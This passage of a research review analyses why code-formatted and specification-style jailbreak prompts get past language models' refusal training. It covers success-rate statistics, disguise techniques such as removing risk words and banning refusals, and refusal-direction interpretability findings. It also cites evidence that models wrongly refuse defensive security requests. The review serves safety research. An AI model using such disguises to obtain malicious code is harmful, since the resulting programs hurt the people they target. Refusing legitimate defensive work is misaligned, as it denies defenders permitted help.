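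The study also compared its method with two others that write prompts in prose. All three had five attempts and used the same model to write the prompts. The prose methods had average success rates of 34% and 37%. On Claude Sonnet 4, neither prose method ever succeeded, while the code method succeeded 90% of the time. This comparison is much better evidence that code prompts have an advantage than the code method's high success rate alone. However, the advantage varies a lot by model, and one of the prose methods reached 90% on Llama 3.3 70B.

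The fixed prompts of Ren and colleagues did much worse on these models, averaging 28.25%, with 6% on GPT-5 chat and 4% on Claude Sonnet 4. This may be because developers had extended refusal training to code in general, or because they had trained their models, or a filter, to recognise this particular kind of prompt, which had been public since 2024.

Results for another code-based method from 2024 help decide between these explanations. In tests by Liang and colleagues, it averaged 85%, including 94% on GPT-5 chat and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4. In *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models. The prompts of Ren and colleagues reached at most 11% on these models, while another older code-based method reached 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52% to 71% on the other three.

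If developers had taught models to refuse harmful code requests in general, both kinds of prompt should have become much less effective. The better explanation for most of these models is that they recognize a familiar pattern, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have broader protection. This inference is not conclusive, because the 2024 method that Liang and colleagues tested encrypts the request as well as putting it in code. The method might still work because the encryption conceals the request.

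Results outside code are also consistent with narrow protection. In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied language games, which alter the wording of a sentence by a rule so that its meaning can still be recovered. They found that defences trained on one form of a game failed on even minimal variations of it. If refusal training on code is equally narrow, a developer could train a model on many examples of one code prompt and still leave it unprotected against similar prompts.

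### Pressure, comments and visible wording

Much of the success of the newer prompts comes from something other than code. On GPT-4o, Liang and colleagues tried several versions of the instruction that accompanies their code:

| What accompanied the code | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Full instruction | 90% |
| Full instruction, reworded | 72% |
| Instruction without the ban on refusals | 32% |
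| Bare request to complete the code | 40% |
| Nothing | 36% |

The last three figures represent 16 to 20 of 50 requests, so their order means little. Code alone succeeded on roughly a third of requests, and the ban on refusals accounts for most of the other successes. Such bans also work in prose, and Wei and colleagues class them as a competing-objectives technique. Without the ban, the code prompts did no better on GPT-4o than the two prose methods, which reached 32% and 50%.

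Liang and colleagues do not give the success rate for the same requests in plain prose, so how much the code itself adds is uncertain. The plain-prose rate is probably well below 36%.

The attacks also rely on comments and other descriptive text in the code. When Liang and colleagues removed this text, the success rate fell from 90% to 20% on GPT-4o, from 96% to 22% on Llama 3.1 70B and from 98% to 26% on Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts mostly state their purpose in this text, so the result weakens any claim that the models fail because the harm is expressed in code.

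But the effect of stripping varied a lot between methods. Under the same filter, the success rate of Ren and colleagues' prompts fell to 2% and 0% on the two Llama models, while that of the encrypting method fell only from 48% to 40% on Llama 3.1 70B. The filter probably works by removing content that some prompts need, and there is no sign that it restores refusal. Sorting the failures into refusals, harmless completions and confused answers would show which of these effects it has.

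The best evidence for concealment in this group of studies comes from requests that are not written as code. *Breaking the Code* (2025) asked coding agents to write malicious code and gave them no existing code to work on. When the requests avoided explicitly malicious keywords, the success rate rose from 15% to 49% on GPT-4.1 and from 19% to 65% on OpenAI's o1. Rewording alone had a large effect, though some of the reworded requests may also have been less clearly harmful, which would exaggerate it.

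The results for Claude Instant show that leaving a request's wording visible did not protect every model. The quality of the disguise seems to matter most on models that are otherwise hard to jailbreak. On Claude Sonnet 4, the jailbreak success rate fell from 90% to 82% or 78% when Liang and colleagues had a different model write the prompts, even though all the prompts were code.

Ren and colleagues added their harmless sorting routine to code prompts with split wording, and the success rate rose from 32% to 42% on GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% on Claude 2. The rate stayed at 0% on both models when they put the routine before the same requests in plain prose.

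So the presence of code alone does not reduce refusal, at least not enough to show in 50 requests. The request itself apparently has to be part of the code. Both competing objectives and coverage can explain this, since a prose request after a sorting routine gives the model nothing to complete and still looks like the prose in its safety training. Concealment is a weaker explanation for the increase for code prompts, because the routine hid nothing, although it did make each prompt longer. The increase was five requests on GPT-4, which could easily be chance, and nine on Claude 2.

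### What success rates leave open

A high success rate after several attempts is weaker evidence of a gap in refusal training than it looks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the arithmetic. If each attempt at a request independently succeeds with probability p, then over K attempts

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts bring the chance of at least one success to about 60%, even though no single attempt has become more effective. Liang and colleagues' first attempts already succeeded 75.5% of the time. Their later gains may come as much from trying again as from revising the prompts.

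Plain prose requests can also reach high rates with repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, with ordinary randomness in its answers. Half of the requests drew at least one harmful answer by the stricter of two scoring methods. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% on the same model with 50 samples per request and much more randomness, though many of those requests were not clearly harmful. A multi-attempt result for code therefore needs a prose baseline with the same number of attempts. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem because they allowed one attempt and set randomness to zero.

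The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight jailbreak methods, including translation into rarely used human languages. Translation ranked first, with a 96% success rate, when the scorer looked only for refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, when a model assessed the answers. On one model, 31 of the 50 selected responses just translated the request back into English. A model completing code could similarly fill in a structure by restating the request.

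A judge that is accurate overall can still distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected success rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

where α is the true rate of success, the true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. In their example, two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of error on each. The same could happen between code and prose answers from one model.

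Ren and colleagues reduced this risk by extracting the answers from the code before scoring them. Liang and colleagues used GPT-5 chat, one of the models under test, as their judge. They checked it against human experts on 300 existing prompts and responses, with about 90% agreement, but not on answers to their own code prompts. They also found that 97% of the programs from successful attacks ran without error. That rules out malformed code as the main explanation, but a program can run without containing anything useful to an attacker.

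Even with better scoring, these studies would have a selection problem, because the researchers designed their prompts to succeed. Liang and colleagues also revised each prompt until it succeeded or they ran out of attempts. Such a search can find a weakness in a model, but it does not measure how often refusal fails on harmful code that nobody has tuned. The successful prompts also differ from plain requests in wording, length, apparent purpose, how strongly they push the model to complete the task, and the form of the answer. The comparison with prose methods kept the number of attempts and the writer the same, but it did not hold these other properties constant. To attribute the difference to code, Liang and colleagues would have needed prose prompts that also banned refusals and described the task just as innocently.

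## Experiments that vary wording and code form separately

*SpecCloak*, by Chen and colleagues, comes closest to separating wording from code form. Its results suggest that wording explains part of the loss of refusal, but its version of code form changes so much at once that the cause of the rest is hard to identify.

### Four versions of each request

Chen and colleagues used 104 tasks from RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for malicious programs such as ransomware and spyware. They wrote each task both in prose and as an engineering specification, and wrote each of those with and without explicit risk words, such as the name of a type of malware. Five open models answered every version, along with 104 harmless requests in prose and another 104 written as specifications. The table gives the refusal rates.

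| Request | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, risk words kept | 100% | 96.15% | 74.04% | 100% | 100% |
| Prose, risk words removed | 66.35% | 50.00% | 41.35% | 37.50% | 54.81% |
| Specification, risk words kept | 0% | 0% | 0.96% | 0% | 8.65% |
| Specification, risk words removed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.73% |
| Harmless, in either form | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

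The models refused none of the harmless requests, so they were not refusing every prose request for a program. But every model except Llama 2 treated harmful and harmless requests almost identically when the requests were written as specifications.

Removing the risk words from prose lowered refusal on every model, by 33 to 63 percentage points, as the concealment explanation predicts. But the models refused at least 37.5% of the prose requests without risk words, and at most 9% of the specifications that kept those words. So the loss of risk words cannot fully explain why refusal fails on the specifications.

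### Working through Llama 3

Llama 3 8B refused 100 of the 104 prose requests that contained risk words, and 52 when those words were removed. It refused none of the specifications, whether or not they contained risk words.

Removing the risk words alone therefore cut refusal by 46 points, and turning the reworded requests into specifications cut it by another 50. Changing the form first, however, cut refusal by the full 96 points, and removing the risk words then added nothing. The effect of the specification on this model thus ranges from 50 to 96 points, depending on which change comes first.

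It is tempting to conclude that wording stops mattering once a request is a specification. The data can't show this, because a refusal rate can't fall below zero. With no refusals in 104 answers, the highest true rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/104) ≈ 2.8%

In prose, removing the risk words cut the odds of refusal by a factor of 25, from 100:4 to 52:52. The same cut would lower a refusal rate of 2.8% to about 0.1%, and one would still expect no refusals in 104 answers. The results would look the same whether the wording had its full effect in specification form or no effect.

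Only Llama 2 refused enough specifications to allow a comparison. Removing the risk words reduced its refusals from 104 to 57 in prose and from nine to seven in specification form. The same proportional drop in specification refusals would have left about five, and the difference between five and seven is far too small to interpret. A milder specification that kept the refusal rate near 50% would be a better test.

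### What else the specification changed

Chen and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the specification format from the effects of the role, the added detail and the demand for code alone, which all came with it. Their template also describes harmful operations in neutral engineering terms, as part of what looks like a legitimate company project. A specification can therefore name a type of malware without fully stating its purpose, because everything around the name sounds like routine IT work. The zeros for specifications with risk words are a problem for the concealment explanation if concealment means hiding keywords, but less of a problem if a good cover story also counts.

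Telling a model to return only code could matter as much as the specification format. Liang and colleagues found that most of their code prompts' success on GPT-4o depended on an instruction that banned refusals. Chen and colleagues did not explicitly ban refusals, but a model told to return only code has no obvious place to put one. In their control experiment with harmless tasks, this instruction also shifted an internal measure of code output much more than the layout of the request did.

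Another experiment in the same paper helps separate form from disguise, though it was designed to test an automated attack. The attack writes harmful requests as specifications and revises them to look harmless. Chen and colleagues tested it on four other models with and without the specification template, using 160 requests each time. They ran the resulting programs in an isolated environment and counted only those that carried out the harmful behaviour.

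| Model | Refusals with template | Refusals without | Working malicious programs with template | Working malicious programs without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 3 | 9 | 83 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 4 | 8 | 62 | 45 |
| o4-mini | 46 | 35 | 53 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 2 | 27 | 16 |

There were 54 refusals out of 640 with the template and 54 without it, so writing already well-disguised requests as specifications did not lower refusal overall. It did raise the number of working malicious programs from 151 to 225, perhaps because a specification contains more information about how to build the program.

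This is good evidence for concealment, with two reservations. Refusal rates on three of the models were already so low that the template could not lower them much further. The prompts without the template may also have kept some of the structure of a technical document, in which case the comparison understates the effect of form.

### Answers that were neither refusals nor harmful programs

Mistral refused none of the specifications without risk words, but 53 of its 104 answers were degenerate, meaning the text had broken down and was unusable. Another four were fragments. An automatic classifier labelled the other 47 as operational, meaning they appeared to do the task. Counting every non-refusal as harmful would give an attack success rate of 100%, even though only 45% of the answers looked usable.

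However, counting only operational answers doesn't always shrink the gap between prose and code. Removing the risk words from prose cut Qwen3's refusals from 104 to 39, but only 21 of the other 65 answers were operational. In specification form, Qwen3 gave 100 operational answers with the risk words and 92 without. The change of wording therefore appears to have more than half the effect of the specification form when measured by refusals, but about a fifth when measured by operational answers.

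If the gap were a measurement artefact, stricter scoring should shrink it, so Qwen3's results count against that explanation. The results aren't conclusive, because nobody ran the programs in this experiment and automatic rules assigned the labels. Chen and colleagues did run the programs from their attack. Across eight models, 29% of the 1,280 requests produced a working malicious program, 10% produced a refusal, and 61% produced neither. Some of the programs in that last group were probably meant to be harmful but didn't work.

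### How far wording matters in prose

Earlier evidence on wording comes from *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024), which is by a different group from *SpecCloak*. It tested eleven models of the time on requests for malicious code. The models refused 60.80% of the prose requests that contained explicit malicious keywords, and 28.43% of those that described what the program should do without such words.

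The 80 requests with keywords and the 102 without were for different tasks, which may have differed in how harmful they seemed. *SpecCloak* largely avoids this problem by using matched requests. The average refusal rate fell from 94% to 50% when only the wording changed.

When Chen, Ning and colleagues added well-known jailbreak templates to requests without keywords, the average refusal rate rose to 36.18%. Some models had presumably learned to refuse prompts that contain these templates. If so, this is another sign that refusal depended on how a request looked, since the templates did not make the requested programs more harmful.

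The same benchmark has 191 prompts that supply existing malicious code and ask the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language. The models refused only 11.52% of these. The prompts differ from the prose requests in task as well as form, so the low refusal rate is not clear evidence for the coverage hypothesis. Translating a harmful program contributes less than writing one, and a model might reasonably treat it as less serious.

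The difference in refusal rates between the two tasks is weak evidence against the competing objectives explanation. If models comply mainly because they tend to finish incomplete code, they should refuse completion less often than translation. They refused completion more often (15.36% against 7.29%), but the two sets used different prompts and both rates are low.

Wording can also cause refusals when the purpose is legitimate. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 requests for defensive work from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others.

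The researchers sorted real requests by vocabulary and did not write each one both ways, although Scale AI, the company behind the study, describes the two groups as equivalent in meaning. Students probably used the word "exploit" more often in requests that were sensitive for other reasons. The refusal count also includes vague answers that avoided useful detail.

One result comes closer to testing wording alone. Requests in which students stated that they were authorised to do the work had a refusal rate of 21.8%. Campbell and colleagues report that the rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7% when they rephrased the refused requests to remove these statements. Some of the fall could be due to trying the refused requests a second time.

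Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning. The models don't seem to refuse based on a list of forbidden words. Predictions of refusal from the presence of sensitive words and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions from a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827.

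That is plausible, but rare words can have a large effect and still be poor predictors. Given the overall refusal rate of 12.2%, only about 5% of requests must have contained the sensitive words, and these account for roughly 40 of the 291 refusals. Either way, the study makes it easier to believe that a harmful request, in prose or code, can probably avoid refusal by resembling ordinary work, if a harmless one can be refused because it resembles an attack.

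### Asking for a program or for information

The choice of test set affects what a comparison between prose and code measures. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) sorted 6,675 prompts from eight public test sets into requests for code and requests for knowledge. Five language models voted on each prompt, and the majority labeled 4,748 as code and 1,923 as knowledge. The other four had no majority.

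An earlier and smaller version, *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), used a different panel of five judges. The two panels gave the same label to 94% of the 3,133 prompts that both labeled, so the distinction doesn't depend much on which panel applies it.

Young and Moody leave testing how coding models respond to the bank for separate work. The closest evidence is their earlier comparison of thirteen coding models, which refused requests for information more often than requests for programs. The bank's labels also describe what a prompt asks for, regardless of its form, so all 473 prompts in *RMCBench* count as requests for code, including those that are partly code themselves.

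In AdvBench, the set that Ren and colleagues and Liang and colleagues used, 393 of the 520 requests are labeled as requests for knowledge. Rewriting such a request as code completion changes both the form of the input and what the model has to produce. If models comply more often with requests for harmful programs than for harmful explanations, some of the success of these prompts could come from the change in output.

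That can't explain the *SpecCloak* results, because Young and Moody's panel labelled all 160 RedCode prompts as requests for code. The models had to produce a program whether the request was written as prose or as a specification. The comparison is better controlled in this respect than the jailbreak studies, but it changes too many other things.

### Recent coding assistants

If refusal training simply failed to reach code, placing a harmful request in a coding task should raise the number of harmful answers. Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, tested this on four recent models inside GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Two came from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash). Each received 204 harmful requests in three ways:

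- as a direct message in the chat;
- in a data file that the model had to read and answer;
- in a single-step code fix, where the model had to add the request and a harmful answer to a program.

In each of the three conditions, the models gave eight harmful answers in 816 trials, or about 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave four of the eight, Gemini 3.5 Flash two, and each Claude model one. All the harmful answers were to the 78 requests about harmful programming tasks, and none were to the 126 more general requests from AdvBench and HarmBench.

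This is strong evidence against a blanket coverage gap in these models. Fixing the code required them to write the harmful answer inside a program, and they still refused, sometimes explaining that they couldn't modify the code in that way. So these models could refuse in the middle of a coding task, an ability they should lack if the output side of the coverage hypothesis were right.

A narrower gap could still exist. In the code fix, the harmful request remained a readable prose sentence. The test therefore resembles one in which Ren and colleagues placed a harmless sorting routine before a plain request, and that also failed to produce harmful answers. Kumar and Maple did not rewrite the requests as code in any of these conditions. Copilot may also add its own instructions or filters, and developers have had years to train models on AdvBench.

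In a longer, multi-step programming session, the same four models gave harmful answers to all 204 requests. The coverage hypothesis could explain this if refusal training contains few such sessions, but the training would then be lacking long tasks rather than code.

The results also don't extend to every recent model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Terra refused only one of the 160 disguised specifications. Researchers would need to test the same prompts on the same models to tell how much of this contrast comes from the developers' training and how much from the quality of the disguise.

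### Whether the harm is still recognisable

The concealment explanation requires that code prompts hide their purpose from the model. One way to check this is to ask a separate model whether the prompts are harmful.

Liang and colleagues tested several such defences against their own prompts, most of which succeed without a defence. SelfDefend, which uses a separate language model to check requests, cut the success rate to between 4% and 14%. Between 76% and 100% of the attacks still succeeded when the defence was Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content, or a filter for improbable text.

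So at least one kind of detector could recognize the harm in most of these prompts. Llama Guard's failure is relevant to the coverage hypothesis because a classifier learns from labelled examples, much as a model does in refusal training. Its training may have covered code poorly, but it may also be worse at understanding the prompts than the model behind SelfDefend.

Commercial filters can also miss requests for malicious programs. One of Young and Moody's judges ran on a service that blocked 115 of the 520 AdvBench prompts, apparently through a content filter. The service blocked only one of the 473 prompts from *RMCBench* and none of the 160 from RedCode, although all of these ask for malicious programs.

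Chen and colleagues tested recognition in more detail. In their detector, one model restates a request in plain prose, describing what the program would do, and a judge then reads both the original and the restatement. Their headline detection rate is 96.88%. The run they report in full used 100 harmful specifications and 100 harmless programming requests, with four judges. Each cell in the table gives the number of harmful requests flagged, then the number of harmless ones.

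| Judge | Original only | Prose restatement only | Flagged in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90 / 12 | 88 / 18 | 98 / 21 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 97 / 37 | 93 / 49 | 100 / 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 46 / 13 | 63 / 0 | 71 / 13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 / 0 | 35 / 0 | 40 / 0 |

With o4-mini as the judge, restating the requests in prose made almost no difference on its own. The judge flagged 90 of the 100 harmful specifications in their original form. Using both versions together raised this to 98, but also led it to flag 21 harmless requests, mostly for tasks such as network administration that can be put to good or bad use.

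The restatement did help Llama 3 and Mistral, which flagged more harmful requests without flagging more harmless ones. Ren and colleagues similarly found that most models were better at recognising harm in an answer when it was in plain text. We can't tell whether the code form or the neutral wording had hidden the harm, because the restatement undoes both. Llama 3 still missed 65 of the 100 harmful requests when they were restated in plain prose.

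Qwen2.5-Coder's 97 detections are weak evidence that it can recognise harmful specifications, because it also flagged 83.7% of a separate set of harmless ones from the original text alone. It seems to have become prone to flagging specifications in general. With o4-mini as the judge, the corresponding figure was 7.7%, so o4-mini could tell harmful specifications from harmless ones. WildGuard, another specialised safety classifier, flagged 27 harmful and 25 harmless requests in the main run, which is hardly better than guessing.

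The results for o4-mini matter most for concealment because the 100 harmful specifications were written to attack that model. Another model judged that 69 of them had succeeded. When o4-mini judged the original text of the specifications, it missed the harm in only ten of the 100, so it must have recognised the harm in at least 59 of the 69 that had worked on it.

This model, then, could recognise the harm despite the disguise. A weaker version of the concealment explanation is still possible. The judge was told to look for harm, whereas a model writing a program may never assess whether the request is harmful, and a disguise might work by preventing that assessment. Under competing objectives and the second version of the coverage hypothesis, the model instead detects the harm while it works and completes the program anyway. The answers alone can't distinguish these possibilities, and outside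 researchers can't examine o4-mini's internal activity.

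## What happens inside the model: refusal and harmfulness directions

With an open model, researchers can check whether a request triggered a harm signal or a refusal signal inside the network, regardless of the model's answer. In the most relevant measurements, code prompts that bypassed refusal produced little of either signal before the answer began. This suggests that the model did not detect the harm, but it doesn't show whether that was because the harm was disguised or because refusal training lacked code.

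### Activations and directions

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that the layer updates and passes to the next. A token's activation can depend on all the tokens before it, so activations near the end of a prompt can carry information about the whole request.

One can think of an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find the direction in this space that goes with harm, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless prompts and subtract one average from the other:

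r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

They do this at one layer and one token position. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which points the same way and has length 1. Researchers then use the direction in three ways:

- Projection measures how far an activation h lies along the direction. The score is h · r̂, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.
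- Steering pushes the activation along the direction, replacing h with h + αr, where α sets the strength.
- Ablation removes the direction, replacing h with h − (h · r̂)r̂.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts at (4, 5) and (6, 3) average (5, 4), and two harmless ones at (1, 1) and (3, −1) average (2, 0). The difference r is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average's dot product with r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, and the harmless average's is 1.2. Adding r to the harmless average moves it to (5, 4), the harmful average. Ablating the direction from the harmful average leaves (1.28, −0.96), whose dot product with r̂ is zero.

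A code prompt at (−2, 3) also scores 1.2, the same as the average harmless prompt, but it lies 5 units from that average, as far away as the harmful average. A low score means the prompt lacks whatever separated the two groups used to build the direction. The model may still represent it very differently from a harmless prompt. This matters for code because most researchers build their directions from prose.

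### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they used 128 harmful instructions, from AdvBench and similar sets, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They read the activations at the chat-format tokens after the user's request, such as the markers that end the user's turn and start the model's. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position. They kept the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing little else.

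Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. When they added the direction at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga could be dangerous.

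These interventions are much better evidence than a correlation, though the direction doesn't fully control refusal. The researchers also removed it permanently by editing the models' weights. After this edit, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but only 22.6% with it.

The direction has two limitations as evidence about the coverage hypothesis. It was computed by comparing harmful and harmless instructions that were mostly prose. It also doesn't separate harmfulness from refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones.

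### A separate harmfulness direction

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They read activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing markers.

Without these markers, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% on Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2. The models received the entire request in both cases, so part of the refusal seemed to form only when they processed the markers.

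To see what each position encodes, the researchers scored each exceptional request by

cos(h, average refused harmful request) − cos(h, average accepted harmless request)

where cos measures how closely two activations point the same way. A score above zero puts the request with the refused harmful ones. At the last token of the request, accepted harmful requests mostly scored above zero and refused harmless ones below it, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the last token of the prompt the pattern reversed, and they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues note that the groups probably overlap and that zero may not be the ideal cut-off.

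They then built a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. To test whether the two have different effects, they followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm. The correct answer was "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Steering along the harmfulness direction made the models tend to answer that the instruction could cause harm, while steering along the refusal direction still produced "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the models judge the request, and doesn't just trigger refusal phrases.

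Other evidence suggests that the harm signal normally feeds the refusal signal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used a tool that breaks activations into many smaller features, and found separate harm and refusal features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing the harm features gave a suppression rate of 0.48 for Gemma and 0.51 for Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for randomly chosen features. It also made the models much less likely to begin with "I", the usual first word of a refusal.

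A jailbreak could therefore work by keeping the harm signal from forming or by stopping it from leading to refusal. Zhao and colleagues saw the harm signal persist in jailbreaks that used optimised strings of characters, persuasion or fixed prompt templates, but those cases don't show which of the two happens with code.

### More than one refusal direction

Later work has complicated the claim that refusal has a single direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal.

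Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model cannot do. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But steering along any of them raised refusal in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

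Ablation revealed a larger difference. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible or otherwise unsuitable requests. If refusals of harmful code also rely partly on their own direction, a measurement along the prose direction would miss some of them. Joad and colleagues grouped refusals by reason, so their results don't show whether code refusals have their own direction.

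### What successful code prompts look like inside Llama

*HARC*, which mainly presents a fine-tuning method, also measured the harmfulness and refusal signals on successful code prompts. The researchers built the two directions for Llama 3.1 8B from 300 harmful AdvBench requests and 300 harmless conversational prompts. They then projected three kinds of successful jailbreak onto these directions: prompts that give the model a persona, harmful requests that another model reworded in prose, and the code prompts of Ren and colleagues. The table gives the results at layer 27 of 32, where the two directions are most distinct.

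| Prompts | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | High | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low | High |
| Reworded prose | Low | High | High |
| Code | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Harmless requests | Low | Low | Low |

Before the model began its answer, the code prompts lay close to the harmless ones on both the harm and refusal measures. The persona prompts kept the harm signal and lost only the refusal signal, so the measurement can detect harm in a successful jailbreak. The researchers report similar patterns for Qwen2.5 7B.

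These results count against competing objectives as the main explanation for these prompts, and against the version of the coverage hypothesis in which refusal training linked harm to refusal only in prose. Both explanations predict a high harm signal, like that of the persona prompts. The results fit better with the model not detecting the harm.

Either concealment or missing training could produce that result, because a model may miss a harmful purpose that is well hidden or one it never learned to recognise in code. The reworded prose prompts make concealment somewhat more plausible, because they lost the harm signal even though they contained no code.

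Those prompts also activated the refusal direction and still succeeded, so the signals do not fully determine the answer. This counts against the paper's general claim that successful jailbreaks suppress refusal before the answer starts. A refusal score at one late layer may miss something that matters later.

A more serious problem is that the comparison has no harmless code prompts. Both directions come from prose, and code may shift activations in ways that have nothing to do with harm. If harmless code scored even lower than harmful code, the model would still be separating them, and the comparison with harmless prose would hide this. If the two scored the same, that would be much stronger evidence that the model fails to register harm in code. Scoring Ren and colleagues' three forms of prompt separately would also help, because a weak harm signal is harder to attribute to disguise when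 the wording is intact than when it is scrambled.

The signals during the answer are harder to interpret. To measure them, the researchers built new directions from the first 32 tokens of harmful, harmless and refused answers. Answers to persona and reworded prompts looked much like other harmful answers. Answers to code prompts also moved away from the harmless group, but not as far.

*HARC* concludes that models recognise harmful content as they write it, even when they missed it in the request, but this is only partly true for code. Llama may have registered some of the harm once it began filling in the details, which would match Ren and colleagues' finding that most models flagged fewer of their own answers as harmful when the answers were in code. But some of the code answers may have contained less harmful content, and the opening of a program is often routine set-up. *HARC* also plots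 each kind of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, which makes it easier to find some signal in every group.

### Refused and successful code prompts

Liang and colleagues compared code prompts with other code prompts. They collected 50 of their own that succeeded on Llama 3 8B, 50 of their own that the model refused, and 50 harmless ones written by another language model. At each layer, they built a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on the harmless prompts from the average on the refused ones.

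In the early layers, the three groups overlapped. From layer 16, halfway through the network, the refused prompts formed a separate cluster, while the successful ones stayed mixed with the harmless ones. The refused prompts' scores on the refusal direction also rose in later layers, while the successful prompts scored about as low as harmless code.

Llama refused some harmful requests written as code, and a consistent internal difference accompanied those refusals. This rules out the most extreme version of the coverage hypothesis, in which refusal never carries over to code. The successful prompts were also code, so the format alone cannot explain why some prompts succeeded and others were refused. The refused prompts may have stated their purpose more openly, as the concealment explanation would suggest, or they may have been closer to something in the model's refusal training. Comparing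 the wording of the two groups would help to choose between these explanations.

The projections themselves are less informative than they look. Write v for the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Then

(refused average · v) − (harmless average · v) = distance between the two averages

which is positive for any two groups whose averages differ at all. The high scores of the refused prompts therefore follow from how Liang and colleagues built the direction. With thousands of dimensions and only 50 prompts per group, even two random samples of the same kind of prompt could look far apart on a direction built from those samples.

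The researchers did not use the successful prompts to build the direction, so the position of those prompts isn't fixed in this way. If the direction captured only random noise, a third group would land about halfway between the other two. The successful prompts lay much closer to the harmless ones, which is evidence that the direction captures something about refusal.

But the finding that successful prompts lack the refusal signal comes close to restating that the model did not refuse them, because the researchers had already sorted the prompts by outcome. They took activations from the last token of the input, which the model uses to choose the first word of its answer. By the late layers, these activations almost have to differ between prompts that lead to "I cannot" and prompts that lead to code.

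Liang and colleagues go further and suggest that Llama failed to detect the malicious purpose of the successful prompts. The last input token is a poor place to test this, because Zhao and colleagues found that activations there group by whether the model refuses, and that harmfulness shows more clearly at the end of the user's request. The persona prompts in *HARC* would also look like accepted requests at the last token, even though the model had represented them as harmful. Measuring activations along a harmfulness direction for the same 150 prompts would be a much better test.

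The steering experiment adds some causal evidence. Liang and colleagues took the direction from the successful prompts' average to the refused prompts' average and added it while the model processed successful prompts. (Their text describes the reverse direction, but the formula and results agree with this reading.) Stronger steering produced more refusals, especially near layer 16. Steering had nearly the opposite effect on prompts that the model had refused, and the model completed the code with harmful content.

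So Llama can still refuse while handling a code-completion prompt if something pushes its activations far enough. This is weak evidence about why it did not refuse at first, since Arditi and colleagues made a model refuse a question about yoga in the same way.

The researchers repeated both analyses on Llama 3.1 70B, using 27 refused prompts, 50 successful ones and the same harmless code. The gap was again widest in the final layers, and steering was again strongest about halfway through the network, near layer 40. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to one small model. However, the repeat has the same circularity, and with only 27 refused prompts, the direction is less certain.

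### The shift towards writing code

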